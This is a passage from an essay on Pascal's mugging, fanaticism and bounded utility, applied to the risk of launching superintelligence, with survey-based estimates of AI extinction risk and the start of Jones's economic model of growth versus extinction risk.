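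That works well for money, since a mugger is unlikely to have 20,000 livres at home. It is harder to see why a magician who can provide a quadrillion days would be less able to provide ten quadrillion. The probability also has to keep falling as the promise grows, however large it gets. If Pascal gives even a 10^−50 chance to the claim that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises, a promise of 10^60 days has an expected value of at least 10^10 days. To be safe from every offer, he would have to be absolutely certain that the claim is false.

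Hanson suggested a reason for the probability to keep falling in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, according to *Pascal's mugging*, an archived Wikipedia article. The idea later became known as the leverage penalty. If one person controls the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so you should initially give the claim that you are that person no more than about a 1/N chance. Multiplying 1/N by N lives gives an expected value of one life at most, however large N is, and the stranger's other implausible claims reduce it much further.

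Yudkowsky objected that the penalty makes some truths impossible to learn. Suppose the stranger claims power over 10^38 people and then rearranges the stars while you watch. If each miracle multiplied the odds in his favour by 1,000, you would need 13 independent miracles to overcome the penalty. But if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that you are hallucinating them all, they can never raise the odds more than about a billionfold, which leaves his claim with a probability of about 10^−29. You would keep refusing him even if his claim were true.

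The penalty also counts against the argument in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". If the 8 billion people now alive jointly determine whether 10^38 others will live, each of us has power over roughly 10^28 people. Someone who dismisses the mugger because of the penalty should be nearly as suspicious of the claim that we live at such a decisive moment. We have better evidence for that claim than for the mugger's Seventh Dimension, because we can see that nobody has settled the stars yet, but it would take a great deal of evidence to offset a factor of 10^28.

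### Sums that have no answer

An agent that gives some probability to every possibility has to consider possible muggers as well as any it actually meets. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that such an agent's expected-value calculations may have no answer.

De Blanc's agent considers every computable rule that fits what it has seen so far. It gives each rule a positive probability, and these probabilities can't shrink faster than some computable function. The agent's utility, the number it assigns to how much it values an outcome, has no upper limit in size. De Blanc chose a series of rules whose payoffs grow like the Busy Beaver numbers, roughly the largest outputs that programs of a given length can produce. These numbers eventually overtake any computable function, so the payoffs repeatedly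 grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Infinitely many terms in the expected-utility sum are then at least 1 in size.

Such a sum has no definite total. If the agent adds 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on, for example, the answer depends on where it stops. The agent therefore can't compare paying the mugger with refusing, because neither action has an expected value. De Blanc concluded that a computable utility function gives actions an expected value under these conditions only if it is bounded, meaning that its values have an upper and a lower limit.

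In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), he extended the result to agents that choose whole policies and listed some ways to avoid it. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, but it would then have to be certain that some coherent descriptions of the world are false. It could also value something other than its own perceptions, or use a utility function that no program can compute. He thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest choice.

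### Fifty thousand trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem also arises without magicians or infinite sums, from a series of trades that each look very attractive.

You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. You accept. He then offers a ticket for 100 years, with a probability another 0.1 per cent lower, and continues in the same way.

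| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | About 2 in 10^22 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so if you maximise expected years, you should accept every trade. After 50,000 trades, you have traded a certain year of life for a ticket with almost no chance of giving you any, and you die that night.

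If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, the last ticket must be better than the first. There are three ways to respond:

- **Recklessness** accepts the conclusion. For any sure good, however large, there is some prize big enough that a tiny chance of it is better.
- **Timidity** rejects at least one of the trades. At some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
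- **Intransitivity** accepts every trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas say little about intransitivity, which has an extensive literature. The usual problem with it is that someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but the first to the last, might pay a penny for every swap and another penny to return to the first ticket, and the devil could then repeat the process.

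### The price of timidity

The most natural way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit. Suppose that saving n people is worth n/(1 + n/10^10) lives, so that the first lives count almost fully but no number of people can be worth more than 10 billion. Saving a billion people is then worth about 910 million lives. Saving 10^38 people is worth just under 10 billion, so a 10^−20 chance of doing it is worth about one ten-billionth of a life, far less than saving the billion.

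The limit has to be low enough to make the gamble a bad one. With a limit of 10^30 lives, the gamble would still be worth about 10^10 lives, and accepting it would still be the better choice. A low limit also affects gambles that don't involve tiny probabilities. If the future of the present civilisation would achieve 99 per cent of the greatest possible value, then S/V is at least 0.99, and the break-even risk of a singularity is at most 1 per cent. Someone who thinks that V is far larger than S can't adopt this answer to the mugger without giving up their case for the singularity.

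Beckstead and Thomas give an example of how cautious a limit on value can make us. Suppose 10^10 happy years would take you very close to the limit, and you can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years would be worth almost nothing, so the extra second of misery could make the first gamble better. The second gamble is not a Pascal's mugging, since the chance of winning is one half.

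A limit on the world's total value also makes our choices depend on distant events. If enough good things happened in other galaxies long ago, the total may already be close to its limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would then add hardly anything. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that life was always this good. If the historians are right, further improvements are worth practically nothing. So although the limit was meant to avoid long shots, the citizens might do better to bet on a far-fetched conspiracy theory about a miserable past, and choose a policy that helps a few people only if the theory is true.

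The philosopher Bradley Monton prefers to ignore outcomes with probabilities below a certain threshold. He named this policy Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested something similar in a 1714 letter. A threshold of, say, one in a quadrillion would justify refusing Bostrom's mugger without limiting how good an outcome can be.

However, it is hard to say what counts as one outcome. An even chance of ten happy years seems well above any threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, and each may be improbable enough to ignore if we list them separately. Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest a better version, which ignores the best and worst extremes of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties.

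Even this version makes the threshold oddly powerful. If the probability of creating 10^80 good lives were just below the threshold and the probability of creating a single good life were just above it, the first gamble would be no better than the second, even if the two probabilities differed by a trillionth of a per cent. A threshold also still permits objectionable gambles. If it is one in 100,000, then for any sure good, there is some larger good such that a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of getting it is better.

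Small risks can also add up. Suppose a factory has 10,000 safety checks, each of which prevents a one-in-two-million chance of disaster, and its manager ignores any risk below a threshold of one in a million. If she considers the checks one at a time, she could skip them all and create a risk of about half a per cent. She should obviously consider them together, but then the threshold applies to a group of decisions, and somebody has to choose which decisions belong in the group.

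Monton also argued that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well if you repeat a gamble often enough for the results to average out, but a person won't live long enough to win a 10^−20 gamble. Wilkinson, whose defence of fanaticism appears below, thinks this may be right for choices about one's own life. He replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so even fanatical gambles will eventually succeed. On Earth, that would take a very long time. If 10 billion people each took one such gamble every day for a century, the chance that anybody would win is about four in a million. The reply is stronger if the universe contains infinitely many people making decisions, which Wilkinson thinks plausible.

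Another argument counts against every kind of timidity. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. The prize is then changed so that, if you win, you have a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1 per cent chance of saving 999, which is clearly an improvement. The next change raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, you have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people, and otherwise you save no one. A timid person has to say, in some case like this one, that the final raffle is no better than the first, although each change multiplied the likely prize by ten and at worst reduced the number saved by one.

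### The price of recklessness

The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and a reckless person should prefer the gamble to any finite prize. But every prize in the gamble is finite, so this person should prefer the gamble to any outcome it could have.

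Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless view faces a version of this problem, whether or not it uses expected value. Any such view must give up one of two principles that seem obvious. One is that if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens, then A is at least as good as B. The other is that a gamble is worse than any alternative that is better than every one of the gamble's possible results.

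Reckless people also become obsessed with infinite prizes. If a tiny chance of a very long life is better than a guaranteed century of life, the same chance of an endless life must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants being almost sure that no infinite reward is possible, and having to choose between using their resources to build a utopia and using them to look for such a reward. If they were obsessed with infinite prizes, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as they became more and more certain that it would fail.

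Someone who finds this absurd may still have to act recklessly if they are unsure which moral theory is right. Some philosophers think we should treat uncertainty about moral theories like any other uncertainty, by taking a weighted sum of the theories' verdicts. Even if you are 99 per cent sure that value has a limit, the 1 per cent chance that it doesn't leaves the weighted sum without a limit. Beckstead and Thomas treat this partly as a reason to doubt that we should handle moral uncertainty this way.

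### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. In his main example, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy minds live in the far future. Most people choose the malaria charity. Wilkinson puts little weight on that reaction because we handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, many would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

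His first argument is a series of trades like the devil's, and he admits that a critic could refuse one of them. His second assumes that multiplying all the stakes by the same number shouldn't change a choice. If saving one person for certain is better than a 90 per cent chance of saving two, then saving a million for certain is better than a 90 per cent chance of saving two million.

Suppose a critic says that a tiny chance of any prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If the critic allows that the tiny chance can be better than saving one person, multiplying both stakes by 1,000 reverses the choice. If the critic says instead that the tiny chance can't beat even the smallest sure good, then somewhere between the tiny probability and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no prize at the lower one, however enormous, is better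 than a trivial prize at the higher one.

Wilkinson's third argument concerns ancient Egypt. You don't know how good or bad life was there and you can't change it, but it counts toward the world's total value. Suppose your uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, which has very fat tails, and is spread over millions of lives' worth of value in both directions. You can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number.

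We can compare the options by how likely each is to reach a given total. Saving one life helps only if the world would otherwise have fallen short by less than one life. If the curve has a spread of a million lives, the chance of that is about 0.3 in a million for a total at the middle of the curve. The gamble helps if it succeeds and the world would otherwise have fallen short by any amount, and the chance of that is about 0.5 in a million for the same total. If the prize is large enough, the gamble has the better chance of reaching every possible total. It is very hard to deny that an option with this property is better.

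So a critic of fanaticism who would reject the gamble on its own must accept it because of uncertainty about ancient Egypt. Wilkinson adds that the philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks our real uncertainty about the rest of the universe has roughly the required shape. If so, Tarsney's argument implies that we should take many gambles with odds as low as one in a billion, and probably lower, without any appeal to expected value.

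In Wilkinson's last argument, the critic is uncertain how good the past was in the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, which archaeologists could in principle investigate. While uncertain, the critic must prefer the gamble to saving the one life. But once archaeologists had settled the question, the critic would prefer to save the one life, whatever the answer was. It seems irrational to hold a preference that you know any further information would reverse.

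In *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) resist the argument about multiplying the stakes by defending attitudes to risk that depend on how much is at stake. A person might accept a 10 per cent chance of failure when two lives are involved but not when everybody's life is. Wilkinson thinks that makes no sense for value itself, since each additional life is worth as much as the last. But someone can agree that every life counts equally and still object to risking all of them together.

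The Indus Valley argument can also be turned against fanatics. Suppose a fanatic holds one St Petersburg gamble and could exchange it for another exactly like it. The fanatic has no reason to prefer the second now, but after learning what the first had paid, would want to exchange that finite prize for the second gamble, whatever the prize was. The fanatic therefore knows that any further information would change their preference. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell concluded in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2023) that the general principle behind Wilkinson's argument is inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions of it can still support fanaticism. His *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) is more practical. It continues Bostrom's dialogue, and in it a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value.

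Both sides' theories have strange consequences. It would be unwise to give up a large and certain good because of Wilkinson's arguments, but equally unwise to dismiss a calculation merely because it includes a small probability.

### Is the singularity a mugging?

Critics often compare arguments about the singularity with Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky replied in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) that the wager fails because the probability is tiny and because other possible gods might punish the behaviour that Pascal's God rewards, not because the prize is large. He complained that people made the comparison as soon as they heard about a large benefit, such as the claim that freezing the dead might give them another thousand years of life. If the chance of that were 5 per cent, it would be an ordinary gamble with a big prize.

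Most of the probabilities in the debate are not tiny. Yudkowsky told den Otter that AI had a 10 to 70 per cent chance of turning out benevolent. Someone who values a good singularity at ten times the present civilisation needs a 10 per cent chance of success to justify risking that civilisation, and no sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities would exclude a 10 per cent chance.

Under the break-even formula, a gamble is worth taking whenever p is greater than S/V, so as V grows, any probability above zero eventually becomes high enough. De Garis's figures would already justify risking everyone alive for a one-in-10^26 chance of an artilect. If Yudkowsky's Apotheosis lasts forever, it would justify the gamble at any probability above zero.

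An infinite prize can be a reason for patience. Someone obsessed with it cares only about the chance of getting it, so they should accept any wait that raises that chance, whatever happens to the people alive in the meantime.

The chance that a catastrophe happens is also different from the chance that one person's action prevents it. Superintelligence might have a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, while a $50 donation changes that chance by almost nothing. The table applies Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar, with 7 billion people at stake. The first row is invented, and the last assumes that the donation saves only as many lives as the same sum would save if spent on bed nets.

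| Action | Change in the chance of extinction | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| A government delays a launch until it is safer | 5 percentage points | 350 million |
| Donors give $500,000 | 1 in 1,750 | 4 million |
| One donor gives $50 | 1 in 17.5 million | 400 |
| One donor gives $50, at the rate for bed nets | 1 in 220 billion | 0.03 |

A government deciding whether to allow a launch can therefore reject fanaticism and still take the risk very seriously. A donor who gives $50 relies on a much smaller probability, but so does a voter, and few people would call voting a mugging. *Pascal's mugging*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares work on existential risk with voting in an election. If a vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding who wins, and the better candidate would benefit 50 million people by £100 each, the vote is worth £500 to them in expectation.

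Adding up what everybody does is one way to tell the two kinds of case apart. Ten million voters together certainly choose a winner, and 10,000 donors who give $50 each have a 1-in-1,750 chance of preventing extinction if Salamon is right. But if all 8 billion people on Earth each paid a different mugger, with Pascal's odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the chance that at least one mugger kept his promise would still be less than one in a million. A probability threshold applied to the group's combined effort would exclude the muggers and keep the donors. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a forum post about a working paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, reports her argument that even people who discount small probabilities have reason to care about the far future.

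Adding up the donations doesn't help if nobody knows whether they work. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) imagines a mugger who asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. The mugger relies on the minute chance that an everyday action affects humanity's future, rather than on magic. If 10^38 lives are at stake, a 10^−37 chance of saving them is worth ten lives in expectation. Buying the drink could also do harm, but a utilitarian who takes 10^38 at face value can't ignore even a very slight reason to think that good is more likely. Donors to a research institute have better reasons than that. But the larger they assume the future to be, the less evidence they need that their money helps, and the more easily they can persuade themselves to give.

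In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney examined how much of the case for longtermism depends on such small chances. Longtermism is the view that our actions matter most for their effects on the far future. He found that the case looks robust if we maximise expected value whatever the odds, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

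Thorstad's use of Tarsney's model shows how this can happen. In that model, spending on humanity's survival beat a certain gain in healthy life only if the risk of extinction was below about 1.3 per cent a century. On their own best estimate, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can choose survival, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent should choose the healthy life. But suppose the second person admits a one-in-a-million chance that the risk is negligible, and that in this case the spending on survival would be worth a billion times as much as the healthy life. That possibility alone makes the spending worth 1,000 times as much in expectation.

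The second person relies on one small probability, that the future is safe enough to last, multiplied by another, that the money makes the difference between survival and extinction. Adding more donors would raise only the second probability. People who want superintelligence to be safe for the sake of those now alive don't need to rely on the vast future or the small chance that it lasts. They still need some reason to think that their efforts, together with other people's, have a real chance of making superintelligence safer.

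## Where the probabilities come from, and how far they disagree

In 1999 Yudkowsky put the chance of a benevolent AI at 50 per cent because he couldn't tell which way it would go. Others have since tried to improve on one person's hunch by breaking the question into steps or by asking many people. The estimates still range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent.

### Nielsen's three steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, considered the chance of a singularity within a hundred years. He divided it into three events. In A, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans. In B, those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent. In C, this changes the world beyond recognition. On his account C requires B and B requires A, so

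p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B),

where p(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens.

Nielsen asked what range of values a reasonable person could defend, given how little anyone understands about brains or intelligence, rather than arguing for particular values. He would have found it hard to take seriously anyone who put A at 1 or 99 per cent, because either figure would require an insight he thought nobody had. The outer columns of the table show the limits of what he considered reasonable, and the inner columns show his more moderate range.

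| Step | Firm sceptic | Moderate, low | Moderate, high | Firm enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| It rapidly improves itself | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| The world changes beyond recognition | 20% | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Singularity | 0.2% | 1.2% | 51% | 73% |

The sceptic and the enthusiast differ by at most a factor of nine on any one step, but their final answers differ by a factor of 365. Even the two moderates' answers differ by a factor of 43. Nielsen was most struck by the sceptic's answer of one in 500, because it is still high enough to take seriously.

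A product like this can easily come out too low. If somebody splits each of the three steps in two and gives every part a cautious-sounding 50 per cent, the answer falls from 12.5 to 1.6 per cent without any new evidence. The formula also leaves out Vinge's other routes to superhuman intelligence, and a slower kind of AI progress that might transform the world without step B. If these routes together had a 5 per cent chance of working when Nielsen's fails, the enthusiast's figure would hardly change, from 73 to 74 per cent, but the sceptic's would rise from 0.2 to 5.2 per cent. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that people tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that can be reached by many paths, and that an intelligence explosion is one of these.

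The break-even formula uses the chance that a singularity turns out well if somebody attempts it. Nielsen's answer is the chance that a singularity happens, so it can't go directly into the formula.

### What researchers and forecasters say

Early surveys focused on when advanced AI would arrive. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a median estimate of a 50 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by about 2040 to 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, respondents to that survey from the philosophy of AI and similar fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, while technical researchers put it at around 7 per cent.

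AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 round, with 738 respondents, and the 2023 round, with 2,778. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of the 2023 respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

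AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. On the same question, the median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. The doubling probably exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and about 47 per cent of respondents in 2023 had already said 10 per cent or more. A small shift was therefore enough to move the median.

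The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, people who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. In its 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

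| Asked in | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| 2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
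| 2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

### Why the answers differ

The estimates differ partly because the surveys define disaster differently. A future in which humanity survives but machines rule over it counts in the AI Impacts question but not in the tournament's. A plague that kills a fifth of humanity would count only in the 2026 panel's question. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which helps explain why its results look far more alarming than those of the other surveys.

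Survey answers can vary with the wording of a question even when the outcome stays the same. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that a human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the general question, which covered every way AI could cause such a disaster and so should have received an answer at least as high. Everyone in the survey also had to assume that machines would someday outperform people at every task, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". That assumption should, if anything, make disaster more likely. But the mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was only 9 per cent, perhaps because the format reminded people of the alternatives.

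The choice of respondents can have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, where the median answer to a similar question was about 50 per cent. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come. Critics suspect that AI Impacts' respondents were also self-selected, since only 15 per cent of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10 per cent in 2024. Grace, in *FAQ*, replies that the invitations didn't mention risk, and that people who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that worried respondents didn't produce the 2023 result, though it gives no reason to think that people who had hardly thought about the question knew the answer.

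Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way AI Impacts framed the question. Researchers do bring up extinction less often when nobody prompts them. According to Portfolio, only 3 per cent of respondents in a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. But a person can think AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity and still worry more about a harm that is nearly certain.

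Individuals' figures are even harder to compare, because each person chooses the period and the conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from researchers at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave extinction a chance of more than 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These three may disagree less than they seem, since Williams could expect a slowdown and Irving could be thinking of the next century. But differences in definition can't explain everything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at under 0.01 per cent, Karnofsky at 50 per cent and Yudkowsky at over 95 per cent.

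### The probability the argument needs

To decide whether to launch a superintelligence in 2030 or 2040, we would need to know how likely the launch would be to succeed at each date, given the safety methods available by then. None of the surveys above includes a question about this. Most of their figures are also unconditional, so they combine the danger of superintelligence with the chance that anyone builds it.

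Suppose two people both give AI a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity this century, and both think only a superintelligence would do it. One thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will build one, and the other thinks the chance is 10 per cent. The first person therefore puts the risk of disaster if one is built at 10 per cent, and the second puts it at 50 per cent. They would give the same answer to a survey asking about the overall risk, but they should give very different advice about whether to launch a superintelligence.

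An unconditional estimate can also be low because the forecaster expects people to be careful. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If a forecaster's estimate of the danger is low because they expect such restrictions, a government can't cite that estimate as a reason not to impose them.

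The panel's two scenarios come closer to what we need. The median estimate of the chance of a mass-casualty catastrophe by 2100 is 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. But the rapid scenario doesn't specify who launches what, or how carefully. A government that slowed AI down also wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by eight points, because a world where progress is slow for technical reasons may differ in other ways from one where governments slow it.

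The definition of success matters just as much. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the five outcomes in 2023, the median probability was 10 per cent for "extremely good" and 5 per cent for "extremely bad". The same answers could therefore support a success probability of 10 per cent or 95 per cent, depending on whether success means a wonderful future or merely no disaster. As a rough illustration, suppose that a wonderful future is worth 10S, where S is again the value of refusing. If every other outcome is worth 0, the gamble is worth S, the same as refusing. If only the extremely bad outcome is worth 0 and the remaining 85 per cent of outcomes are each worth about S, the gamble is worth about 1.85S.

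### Whether anyone can be calibrated about extinction

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10 per cent likely happen about one time in ten. People tend to be overconfident. Nielsen cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. The experimenters could measure this because they tested many words. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score them.

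Survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose an observer in 2022 thought the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the AI experts' 3 per cent were equally likely to be right. Those estimates imply survival probabilities of 99.62 and 97 per cent, so if humanity reaches 2100, the observer's confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50 to 50.7 per cent.

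Forecasters can build a record on questions that will be answered sooner. Insider.gr's summary of a *Bloomberg* analysis calls the Forecasting Research Institute's panel the best attempt so far, because the institute measures the accuracy of its forecasts. The panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. If such an event happens at all, both groups expect even odds that it comes by 2035, which makes the chance by then roughly one in three. A record on such questions would be useful evidence about who understands AI, but a person could predict accidents very well and still be wrong about whether one could kill everybody.

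Past forecasts of when AI will outperform people give reason for caution. In 2016, AI researchers put a 50 per cent chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By late 2024, that date had moved to 2042. This doesn't prove that the first forecast was careless, since people should revise their forecasts when they learn something new. But the date also depends heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 2024 answer was 2098, even though the two events sound almost the same.

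Agreement is not a sign of accuracy if everyone relies on the same sources. In November 2026 Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than the researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published surveys, and 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Human experts read the same surveys, so some of their agreement may have the same cause.

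Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped create modern AI, thought a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

### Ranges, and refusing to give a number

Nielsen responded to this uncertainty by giving a range, which is more honest than giving a single figure. A range can also show whether the uncertainty affects a decision. Someone with a break-even risk of 90 per cent would prefer the gamble to permanent refusal whether the risk was 0.38 per cent or 50 per cent, so more precise estimates wouldn't change their mind.

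The same range greatly affects how long a delay is justified. On the person-affecting view, at the present death rate, removing a launch risk of 0.38 per cent would justify a delay of about six months, removing a risk of 3 per cent about four years, and removing a risk of 10 per cent about thirteen years. A superforecaster and an AI researcher might therefore agree that people should build superintelligence but disagree by a decade about when.

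A range doesn't tell us what to do when the break-even risk falls inside it. If a good singularity is worth only 1.1S, the break-even risk is about 9 per cent. That lies between the median and the mean of the 2023 answers, 5 and 16.2 per cent. Someone who considers all 1,321 answers equally credible should use the mean, because expected value changes in proportion to the risk, and should therefore refuse. The median would favour going ahead. (Karnofsky's adjustment for vague estimates applies here too, but it requires a prior.)

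Some critics would rather not put numbers on such events. Grace concedes that there is little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable, but argues that guessing is unavoidable, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on what it will do. By the break-even formula, an official who expects a good singularity to be worth 2S and allows the launch in order to maximise expected value is acting as though the risk is below 50 per cent, even if they never say so.

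This reply is right that an official who declines to give a number is still making a bet, but others can infer from the choice only whether the official's estimate is above or below the threshold. They can infer even less if the official has other reasons for the choice. An official who forbids the launch may think the risk is above 50 per cent, or may put it at 5 per cent and object to risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. If the official states the estimate, others can at least argue with the estimate and the objection separately.

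## Jones's economic model: how much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Anyone who accepts a risk of extinction for the sake of a singularity needs some idea of how much better life would be afterwards. Most earlier writers assumed it would be enormously better. The Stanford economist Charles I. Jones instead started from how people trade money against the risk of death. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth.

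In Jones's model, AI raises the growth of consumption per person to 10 per cent a year, compared with the 2 per cent Americans have been used to, but it may also kill everyone. In one variant, AI causes a singularity, which Jones defines more narrowly than Vinge did, as consumption becoming infinite.

### What another dollar is worth

An extra thousand dollars a year matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and a parameter called gamma measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of their next dollar falls to a half if gamma is 1 (known as log utility), to a quarter if gamma is 2, and to an eighth if gamma is 3. Gamma also measures risk aversion, because the higher it is, the more a loss outweighs a gain of the same size.

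The model also needs a value for life. American estimates value the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. That is roughly six times the $40,000 the average American consumed in a year.

Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and let being dead have a value of 0. The value of a year of life is then

6 + ln c if gamma is 1,

7 − 1/c if gamma is 2,

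6.5 − 1/(2c²) if gamma is 3.

All three formulas give 6 today, but they differ greatly for rich societies. With log utility, the value rises slowly but without limit as consumption grows. It can never exceed 7 with a gamma of 2, or 6.5 with a gamma of 3.

Suppose consumption jumps at once if the gamble succeeds and stays at today's level if we refuse it. The break-even risk is 1 − S/V, where S is the value of refusing and V is the value of success. If consumption becomes infinite, that risk is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, when gamma is 2, and 1 − 6/6.5, or about 8%, when gamma is 3.

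| Consumption after success | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| A million times | 70% | 14% | 8% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14% | 8% |

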